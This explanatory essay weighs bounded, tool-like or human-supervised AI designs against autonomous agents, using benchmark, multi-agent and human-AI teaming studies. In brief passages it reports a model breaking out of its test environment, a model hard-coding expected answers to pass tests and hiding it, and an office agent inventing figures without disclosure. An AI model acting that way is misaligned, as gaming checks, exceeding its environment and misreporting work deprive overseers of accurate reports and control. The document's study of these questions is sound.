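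Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that developers will get agents even if they set out to build tools. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, because harder and longer tasks take more initiative. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. They also cite Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training had rewarded it for passing programming tests, and it sometimes passed them by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem, though nobody had asked it to cheat. Users reported that it sometimes hid this.

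These cases are good evidence that training for results can produce persistence that developers did not intend. But both models were working on tasks in environments where they could take actions, and their developers had trained them to succeed at such tasks. The cases are much weaker evidence about how a system trained only to make accurate forecasts would behave.

### Two replies, and what reasoning models did to them

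The computer scientist Boaz Barak answered the argument about intelligence in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). He compared GPT models to a forklift, which lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter but has no goals of its own. Barak thought the models supplied intelligence that either people or agents could use. Developers had built that intelligence almost entirely by training models to predict the next piece of text. He estimated that prediction made up 99.9% of the computing behind an agent built on GPT-4, with a little further training to make it an agent. Training a large model can take trillions of small adjustments, and a system could not make that many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time.

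Barak accepted that developers could turn a predictor into an agent, and did not claim that tools could match the economic benefits of agents.

The history up to 2023 supports Barak. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in this kind of training, known as pretraining. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Pretraining fits a model to a fixed external dataset, whereas reinforcement learning uses text that the model generates (*RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, 2026).

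The balance of computing between pretraining and later training shifted quickly. In June 2025 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that laboratories were still spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. It later reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement had come from later training. Genewein and colleagues found that by 2026 the later stages had begun to match or overtake pretraining as the largest use of computing. Those stages often combine reinforcement learning on artificial tasks with carefully selected data.

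Barak's 99.9% figure is therefore out of date, and Branwen was right that models can learn a great deal from their own attempts that they had not learned from static text. Barak was still partly right, because reasoning models start from a pretrained predictor. The largest gains for o1 also came on problems whose answers a computer can check.

People can still use a model trained with reinforcement learning as a tool, without letting it act alone. For example, a model that has practiced on a million mathematics problems can be used only to answer questions for an engineer who makes the decisions. Reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with non-agentic designs such as LawZero's. Rewards for correct proofs may be compatible with these designs, but rewards for completing tasks in a web browser train the goal-directedness that they are meant to lack.

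Drexler's main reply to the case for agents is that people value services, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. Developers could provide all these services with specialized systems, including some that develop new services on request and some that are agents with limited tasks. They could still use reinforcement learning, training each system for its own job. A single agent with every ability and its own long-term goals would then add risk without offering anything customers couldn't already buy.

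AI has not specialized as Drexler expected. General models now write code, translate and plan trips. This fits what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computing tend to beat hand-built ones. Genewein and colleagues observe that the specialists in today's teams of AI agents are often the same general model with different instructions, and that the teams gain mostly from working in parallel. But a general model can still provide a limited service. A company can give it a translation job and no access to anything else, and the model does not become an agent just because it is also able to plan a trip.

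Drexler thought somebody would probably build powerful general agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to build them. The AI services Drexler described would also make such agents easier to build.

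## Do systems built from fixed parts fall behind general agents?

Many bounded designs divide a task into parts with set inputs and outputs, so that people or software can check each part separately. Drexler's separate AI services are an ambitious version. At a travel company, one part might turn a customer's email into dates and a budget, another might search for flights, and another might prepare the booking for a clerk to approve. If the dates are wrong, the clerk can tell which part failed. Critics object that such divisions reflect how people think a job should be done, and that AI methods built on ideas of that kind have repeatedly lost to methods that use more computing.

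### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws this conclusion from seventy years of AI research. In chess, most researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put great effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search, which proved irrelevant once programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Deep learning has since further reduced the role of human knowledge in speech recognition.

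Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. The amount available hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a somewhat longer period, search and learning can use the extra computing, while hand-built methods level off.

The argument against modular AI can be set out as follows:

1. Methods that build in human knowledge of a task eventually lose to general methods that use more computing.
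2. A system with fixed parts builds in human knowledge of the task.
3. An agent that chooses its own steps is a general method that uses more computing.
4. Systems with fixed parts will therefore eventually lose to agents.

The second premise is the weak one, because designers can fix parts in two different ways. A designer may prescribe a method, such as finding the faulty file before writing any repair, which is the sort of knowledge Sutton warns about. But a designer may instead prescribe only what a part receives, what it must deliver, which tests the result must pass and what the part has permission to change. For example, a rule that a clerk approves every payment doesn't prescribe how to find a good flight, so a general model can still search for flights with as much computing as the company will pay for. Sutton grants that human knowledge and computing "need not run counter to each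 other", but adds that in practice they tend to.

Boundaries between parts can still lower performance. If a customer wrote in an email that they would be happy to leave a day earlier, but the flight-searching part receives only dates and a budget, it cannot use that information.

### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow paths that programmers wrote in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. A workflow for writing a report might prompt a model for an outline, check the outline against some criteria and then prompt for the text. An agent would decide for itself whether to search, outline or rewrite, and when the report was finished. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes fixed workflows as a way to turn human expertise into explicit logic,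 so the second premise does hold for many of them.

However, a workflow is not necessarily a bounded system, since it could pay refunds all night without anyone's approval. An agent could spend an hour working out a software repair in an isolated copy of the program and then let a programmer decide whether to use it. Comparisons of workflows and agents therefore show how much a system loses when its steps are set in advance, but little about how much it loses by waiting for a person.

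### Agentless and the agents that overtook it

Software repair is the best test case because researchers have run both designs on the same problems. SWE-bench, the usual benchmark, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from the code-sharing site GitHub. A system is given the report or request along with the code, and must produce a change, called a patch, that passes a set of tests.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether this work needed agents at all. Their pipeline has three phases, and the model never decides what to do next:

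- **Localization.** The model picks suspicious files from a list of the project's files, then the relevant functions within them, then the places to edit.
- **Repair.** It writes 40 candidate patches, ten for each of four guesses about where to edit.
- **Validation.** It writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The pipeline runs these and the project's existing tests on the candidates and chooses the most common patch among those that do best.

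Using GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of the 300 problems in a smaller version of the benchmark, at $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent, a general agent using the same model, solved 18.3% at $2.53 per problem. That is about $2.20 per successful repair for the pipeline and $13.80 for the agent. Xia and colleagues thought that the number of possible actions easily confused agents of the time, and that one wrong step could spoil later ones.

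Some agents beat Agentless on score or cost. One closed commercial system solved 43% of the problems, and Moatless solved 24.7% with GPT-4o at $0.14 per problem, which made it cheaper per repair than Agentless. But Agentless had the highest score of any open-source system, and OpenAI adopted it to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

The pipeline's lead depended on the model. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) ran nine models in an adapted Agentless pipeline and in two general agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The table shows the share of Python problems solved by five of the models.

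| Model | Agentless pipeline | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 48.2% | 28.8% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4% | 24.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 45.8% | 52.2% |

The pipeline won with eight of the nine models and lost with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Replacing Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 raised the pipeline's score by only 2.2 points, but raised OpenHands' by 13.2 and SWE-agent's by 21, as Sutton's argument predicts. The newer model was evidently much better at working through a problem over many steps, an ability the pipeline could not use.

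But pipelines can also improve with extra computing. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for an Agentless-style pipeline. With one patch and one test per problem, it solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. With 40 of each, it solved 60.4%, then the best result for a fixed workflow. After further training on 5,000 recorded agent runs, the same model solved 48.6% as an agent in a single attempt, about the same as the pipeline with one patch. Yang and colleagues conclude that pipelines are a good way to teach a model skills it can later use as an agent.

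Larger repairs were harder for the pipeline. About a third of the problems in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, whose reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. They found that Agentless had difficulty editing several files and scored poorly, and they reported their results with SWE-agent instead.

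General agents now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% for $1.29 per problem and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% for $0.10. Both ran in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and lets it decide how to proceed. The agent is very simple; SWE-bench's website describes a July 2025 version as 100 lines of Python. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

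These results show that Agentless has lost its price advantage, although much of the improvement comes from better and cheaper models. None of the 88 entries is a fixed pipeline, so the results do not show how one would do with the same models. Epoch AI notes that all current entries on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, also run in mini-SWE-agent. Developers seem to have concluded that fixed repair pipelines are no longer worth testing. They are probably right that pipelines would not get the highest scores, but the benchmarks no longer measure how far behind agents they would be.

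### When does dividing the work help?

Dividing a task works best when the parts do not depend on one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled test, which compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team in 260 combinations across nine models and six benchmarks. The agents worked separately in the first kind of team, followed a coordinator in the second, talked to each other in the third, and had both a coordinator and direct conversation in the fourth. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

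| Task | Solved by a single agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Common business tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, one agent can study regulatory news while others read company filings or assess the effect on operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. With a coordinator, success rose from 35% to 63%. The Minecraft tasks involve crafting an object through a series of moves, each of which changes what is possible next. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see it, and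 used up its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If so, teams should lose their advantage on any given task as models improve, though people will also assign harder tasks. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in held-out results. One kind of team also did slightly better than a single agent on business tasks, even though the single agent already solved 63% of them. For software repair, each combination attempted only 20 problems.

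The teams in that study still chose their own steps. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing fixed workflows. They compared a single agent with six multi-agent designs, all using GPT-4.1 and the same tools. One of these designs, Jarvis, always plans the task, selects models, carries out the work and writes the response, in that order. On ten benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, reading and coding, Jarvis scored 69.3% and the single agent 76.7%, though Jarvis used about a third as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge).

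On GAIA, a benchmark of web searches, file inspection and tool use, Jarvis solved 46.7% of the tasks and the single agent solved 37.6%, with Jarvis using 28% fewer tokens. A fixed procedure can therefore outperform an agent even on tasks that seem to need one. But the difference was 15 tasks in a single run of 165, so chance may explain part of it.

Extra checking by other copies of a model did not reliably help. In ChatEval, another of the six designs, agents with different roles discuss an answer before submitting it. It used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and scored lower overall. In a sample of 371 school mathematics problems, it changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only six. But it scored 85% on tests of following precise instructions, compared with 63% for the single agent.

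Larger teams also need more coordination. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

### General models inside fixed structures

One general model can fill every role in a fixed structure. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) had a single model carry out whole workflows in one conversation, taking each role in turn while ordinary code decided which role came next. The single model performed about as well as separate copies of it and cost less, because it did not have to process the same background again for every role. The drawback for safety is that every step has access to everything that came before. To keep a customer's emails from the part that makes payments, a designer has to separate the parts and pay for the repeated processing.

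Developers also put agents inside fixed structures. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) places mini-SWE-agent within set phases of a repair. Code enforces some of the rules. Others are instructions to the model, and developers check the records afterwards to see whether it followed them. Enforcing rules in code may also save money. In a project to translate scientific software, *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two similar agent loops, and the one that enforced its rules in code was cheaper.

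Added structure can still improve strong agents, but it raises the cost. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) gives an agent tests that reproduce the bug and a diagnosis of what happens when they run. With these, the agent solved 2 percentage points more problems on SWE-bench Verified than mini-SWE-agent did, and the cost per problem rose from $0.23 to $0.43, or about $10 for each additional repair. The structure was much better value on SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent alone failed more often. There it solved 8 to 9 points more problems and raised the cost per problem from $0.52 to $0.64, or about $1.40 for each additional repair.

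A workflow's performance depends on its structure. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses formal verification, a mathematical check, to test whether workflows are well constructed. Those that passed solved an average of 67.3% of 50 hard software problems, compared with 56.7% for those that failed. Poor results from one workflow are therefore weak evidence against others.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that rankings do not show whether extra accuracy is worth its cost. On Vals AI's figures, running all 500 problems with Claude Opus 5 would cost about $595 more than with DeepSeek V4 Pro and solve three more. That is roughly $200 per additional bug fixed, which is worth paying only if leaving the bug unfixed would cost more.

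Fixed workflows have the advantage of being predictable. A booking workflow that always makes five calls to a model costs about the same each time, and its developers can test every path through it. An agent might take five steps for one customer and fifty for the next, which makes it harder to quote a fixed price or guarantee a response time. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems whose steps nobody can predict. A travel company could use a workflow for ordinary bookings and an agent to propose new routes for stranded travelers, with a clerk still approving the purchase.

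## Does human supervision improve or worsen AI work?

A clerk who approves every booking costs money and takes time, and the company benefits only if the clerk's decisions improve the bookings. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for complementarity in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons.

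Vaccaro and colleagues express each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation (how widely they vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, *g* = 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
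| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average a company would have done better still by using either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The results differed between two tasks in one study, both with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and reached 69% with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI's help raised people's accuracy from 81% to 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

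The type of task mattered too. Teams did worse than the better partner working alone when choosing among set options (−0.27) and slightly better when creating text or images (+0.19), though that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

The −0.54 means that where the AI is already better than people, keeping a human decision-maker instead of using an autonomous agent lowers the average quality of a company's work. But in over 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, and their average result was positive (+0.22), though again uncertain. The experiments also scored average performance, so a clerk who makes a few more small mistakes but stops one ruinous payment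 would score badly and could still be worth employing.

Most of those systems predate modern chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35, so the shortfall evidently persists with more capable AI. Teams did better when people and AI divided the work, although that pattern may reflect other differences between the experiments.

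### Helping before replacing

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of when complementarity should appear. In its model, a person and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity, such as how long a traveler will need to change trains in Lisbon. The person's evidence has precision *h*, the AI's evidence has precision *a*, and general background knowledge has precision *p*. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a higher number means better evidence. The person already has a fraction λ of the AI's evidence.

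A person who allowed for this overlap perfectly could never do worse by listening to the AI. They would also improve on the AI whenever they knew something it did not. Real people tend to treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, so they count the shared evidence twice. Their expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The person alone has an error of 1/(p + h), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(p + a). The table uses these formulas with *p* = *h* = 1 and an overlap of 0.67.

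| AI's precision | Error of person alone | Error of person with AI | Error of AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

A weak AI makes the person slightly worse, because the double counting does more harm than the new information does good. When the AI is as good as the person, the pair does better than either alone. When the AI is somewhat better than the person, the pair does better still, but the AI alone does best.

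Complementarity therefore occurs only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. With these numbers, complementarity lasts while the AI's precision is between 0.68 and 1.10. If the overlap is 0.45, the AI helps from the start and the pair stays ahead until the AI's precision reaches 1.55. If the overlap is 0.75 or more, complementarity never occurs.

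Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. The conclusion depends on both conditions, and the second may not hold. People might learn to discount what they and the AI both know, or software might show them only what they have missed. The conclusion also fails if the person and the AI share no evidence, since together they then always have a smaller error than the AI alone. A clerk who reads the same emails as the booking system adds little, but one who has spoken to the customer by phone may know that the customer can't manage stairs.

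Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if people and AI make mistakes on too many of the same cases, no method of choosing between their answers based on confidence can beat the better partner. The proof does not cover discussions in which the person and the AI arrive at a new answer together.

### What happened in chess

Chess went through all of these stages. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, the computer did most of the playing, while the human, often not a grandmaster, picked among the moves it suggested. The human's choices still contributed a lot to winning. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games,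 some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

It is less certain when computers alone became the best chess players. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports an estimate that they had overtaken even the best human-computer teams by 2017. Whatever the exact date, people remained useful partners for at least ten years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

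Chess is an unfavorable case for human supervision because the human and the program both see the whole position and nobody disputes who won. In hotel booking, a human clerk can have information the AI lacks, and customers disagree about what makes a good hotel. The pace of AI progress is less reassuring, because chess programs improved over decades, whereas general AI models can now go from much worse than professionals to comparable with them in a year or two.

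### Agents and paid workers

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao et al., 2025) compared agents with 48 paid freelancers on 16 office tasks, including analyzing data, writing reports and designing a logo. Three freelancers did each task, using whatever software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, all of which are now at least a year old.

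On tasks that both agents and humans completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. A freelancer charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on the model, a saving of 90% to 96%. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. They also hid some of their failures. One agent that could not read scanned bills invented plausible amounts and delivered them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

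Under the break-even rule for reviews, these savings can still pay for a lot of supervision. Even with the more expensive model, the $22.40 saved per task would pay for about 27 minutes of checking at $50 an hour. Whether that is enough time depends on the mistake. A reviewer can compare five bills with a spreadsheet in a few minutes, but one who looks only at the spreadsheet will miss the mistake.

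Some of the freelancers used AI themselves. Those who used it for a single step, such as finding ideas for a design, worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it. Those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. This is weak evidence for the bounded approach, because only about a dozen of the 48 freelancers used AI, and about three of those used it for a whole task. The freelancers also were not randomly assigned to these methods, so those who handed over everything may have been less skilled to begin with.

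*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the ability to find and combine information from thousands of office files, including old versions and irrelevant documents. Twenty experts who were free to use agents met 80.7% of the grading criteria on a set of 100 tasks. The best agent working alone met about 60%, and the average agent met 45.1%. The agents ran on models from early 2026, such as GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4. They did much worse on hard tasks than on easy ones, while the experts' scores hardly fell. The comparison shows that removing the experts would have lowered the quality considerably, but it can't show whether experts with agents do better than experts alone, because nobody tested the experts without agents.

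*ProSoftArena* (2026) tested supervision more directly. A person watched an agent use the programming editor VS Code, took over when it went wrong, and then handed control back. The test probably used only about 15 of the harder tasks, since every reported percentage is a multiple of one fifteenth.

| Model | Alone | Agent could ask for help | Person could take over | Human working time per task with takeover |
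|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 62 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% | 48 seconds |

Both models date from 2025, and Qwen2.5-VL was weak even then. Takeover raised its success rate tenfold but did not save much labor. Experts working alone averaged 83 seconds on tasks of this level, across all the software in the benchmark. Someone also had to watch the agent between interventions. Letting the agent ask for help would remove the need to watch it, but these agents asked only once every three to five tasks and usually failed without asking.

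Toloka, which sells a service combining AI with human experts, reports the most favorable result for supervision. In its *Tendem* (2025), reviewers rated work on 94 business tasks without knowing which system had done it.

| | Tendem (AI and experts) | Freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Median time | 16.4 hours | 35 hours | 6 minutes |
| Median price | $32 | $50 | part of a subscription |
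| Average price | $69 | $48 | part of a subscription |

Toloka chose the tasks and recruited the reviewers, and only one reviewer rated each task. It also hired the cheapest acceptable freelancers. Because it did not test its own AI on these tasks without the experts, it is unclear how much the experts contributed. Even if the results are accurate, the better work is slow, and a client who needs a market summary before lunch can't wait 16 hours for it.

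The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly such results go out of date. It measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

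Wang and colleagues and Toloka ran their tests around the time of the 2.5% score, when an unsupervised agent was a poor choice for almost any such project. Professionals still do better on most projects in the index, so most of this work remains in the range where Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams gain, though that range shrank a great deal in thirteen months. Clients could simply hire a person when nearly every AI result was bad, but now that four in ten are good, someone has to work out which ones.

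### Doctors with and without AI

Some of the best comparisons come from medicine, where researchers can give doctors and AI the same written cases and score their answers blind. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 did no better than doctors without it, and significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use the model well.

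*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested this with a structured procedure built around GPT-4. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed, with arguments for and against each diagnosis. The trial randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the AI's assessment either before or after giving their own.

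| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The cases and scoring were the same as in the earlier trial, and the AI alone performed about as well in both, so the improvement probably came from the procedure. This suggests that some of the poor results for human-AI teams reflect bad design. The doctors still added nothing measurable to the AI's score. The differences between the last three rows are too small for a trial of this size to confirm.

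Here the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well overall as those who gave their own first, and scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This runs against the conventional advice that doctors should think first to avoid anchoring on the AI's answer. One reason may be that the AI also anchored on the doctor's answer. When the doctor went first, the AI's list, which was supposed to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion is of little use if it repeats the first, so a designer could have both answer before either sees the other's response.

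Seeing the AI's opinion after forming their own raised doctors' scores on the diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. The model was old by 2026 standards, and better models make it harder for a doctor to add anything.

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that doctors who check AI's work will probably make it worse wherever AI alone is consistently better. *Medical Economics* reports that they cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis along with a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. They also cite a Microsoft system that diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors. Those doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison exaggerates the AI's lead over ordinary practice.

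Emanuel and colleagues have less evidence from real patients, but it is more informative. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those who received ordinary care. Much of that gain probably came from not waiting for a clinician, the kind of delay that Branwen expects to favor agents. They acknowledge that most other studies used simulated cases, and that a few recent ones found that doctors did as well as AI or better. Two of the four authors have financial interests in AI companies.

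Doctors can still improve on AI when their errors differ from its errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several people with several AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. Guo and colleagues' theory predicts this result. But this form of supervision requires several doctors to diagnose each patient, which a hospital might arrange for a suspected tumor but not for a sore throat.

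### When the work arrives faster than people can check it

Supervision that improves each piece of work can still limit how much work gets done. Programming provides the clearest evidence, since companies keep detailed records of it. At the company where developers doubled their output of code changes, He and colleagues followed 802 developers and found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed. This is encouraging for AI-assisted work under human review, but the company reverses a change only after somebody notices a serious problem, so the measure misses code that works now and will be hard to maintain later.

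Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep pace. If writing code became 2.8 times faster and the whole process only 1.3 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that writing code originally took a little over a third of the total time. Human review would account for only part of the rest.

The weak growth in downloads suggests that customer demand would still be a limit even with full autonomy. A company can let agents write and approve a hundred new features, but customers may not want them.

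### Why supervisors miss mistakes

People often accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. They also overrule good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Both lower the quality of supervised work, but automation bias is more dangerous when the supervisor's job is to stop an agent from doing harm.

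In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people supervising a web-browsing agent that displayed its plan, a description of each action and screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 participants each. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant, ordering a pizza with two side dishes, read in the agent's log that it had added all three items and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

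The researchers then designed a better display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were hardly more accurate. When they did miss an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Twelve participants are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that companies may be wrong to treat a readable log as a safeguard, because a clear account of the agent's work can reassure supervisors without helping them check it.

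Supervisors may also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

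Evidence from earlier technologies is mixed. Reviews of dozens of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their ability to fly by hand, but get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, which are much the same abilities a person needs to supervise an AI agent.

Loss of skill would also strengthen the case for removing the supervisor. In the earlier example from Amin and colleagues' model, the AI alone became the best choice once its precision reached 1.10. If the person's precision falls by a fifth and the overlap stays the same, that point drops to about 0.85. The AI could then outperform the pair without improving. A company that wants its clerks to remain useful as supervisors may therefore have to let them make some bookings unaided to keep them in practice, even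 though the work is slower.

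## Does scientific research need autonomous AI?

Scientific research consists of several kinds of work, and not all of them require action. Systems that only give advice seem poorly suited to the kinds that do, where scientists learn by intervening in the world and seeing what happens. Branwen's robot arm could not learn to grip from recordings of random movements, and a chemist who only reads papers will not learn which recipes fail.

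*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries lithium ions through a solid-state battery, as its running example. A research team first chooses a question, such as whether to look for better conductivity or for a material that is cheap to manufacture. It then forms hypotheses about why ions move slowly in known materials, designs an experiment to distinguish between them, runs it and judges the result.

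Forming hypotheses, designing experiments and judging results are mostly prediction tasks. Choosing a question also depends on what people want. A system can forecast how far each line of work would improve a battery, but the team still has to decide whether price matters more than range. Only running the experiment requires action by definition, since a person or a machine has to heat the powders and take the measurements. A bounded system could therefore do much of the research if people ran the experiments. The disagreement is over how much slower or worse the research would be.

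### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues describe a research cycle of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The system weighs theories by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

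A theory's prior probability shrinks exponentially with its length, so a theory that takes 10 extra bits to write down starts out 1,024 times less likely. The system keeps many theories at once and averages over them to produce its answers. If the team asks whether a new compound will conduct well, the system might answer "30%", and nothing in its training would make it prefer one outcome to the other.

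LawZero has since added contextualization and consequence invariance. Contextualization changes the training data to separate facts from statements about them. For example, "this compound is stable" becomes "someone wrote that this compound is stable", so the system can estimate whether the claim is true instead of imitating the writer. Consequence invariance means the system is trained without feedback about the effects of its answers.

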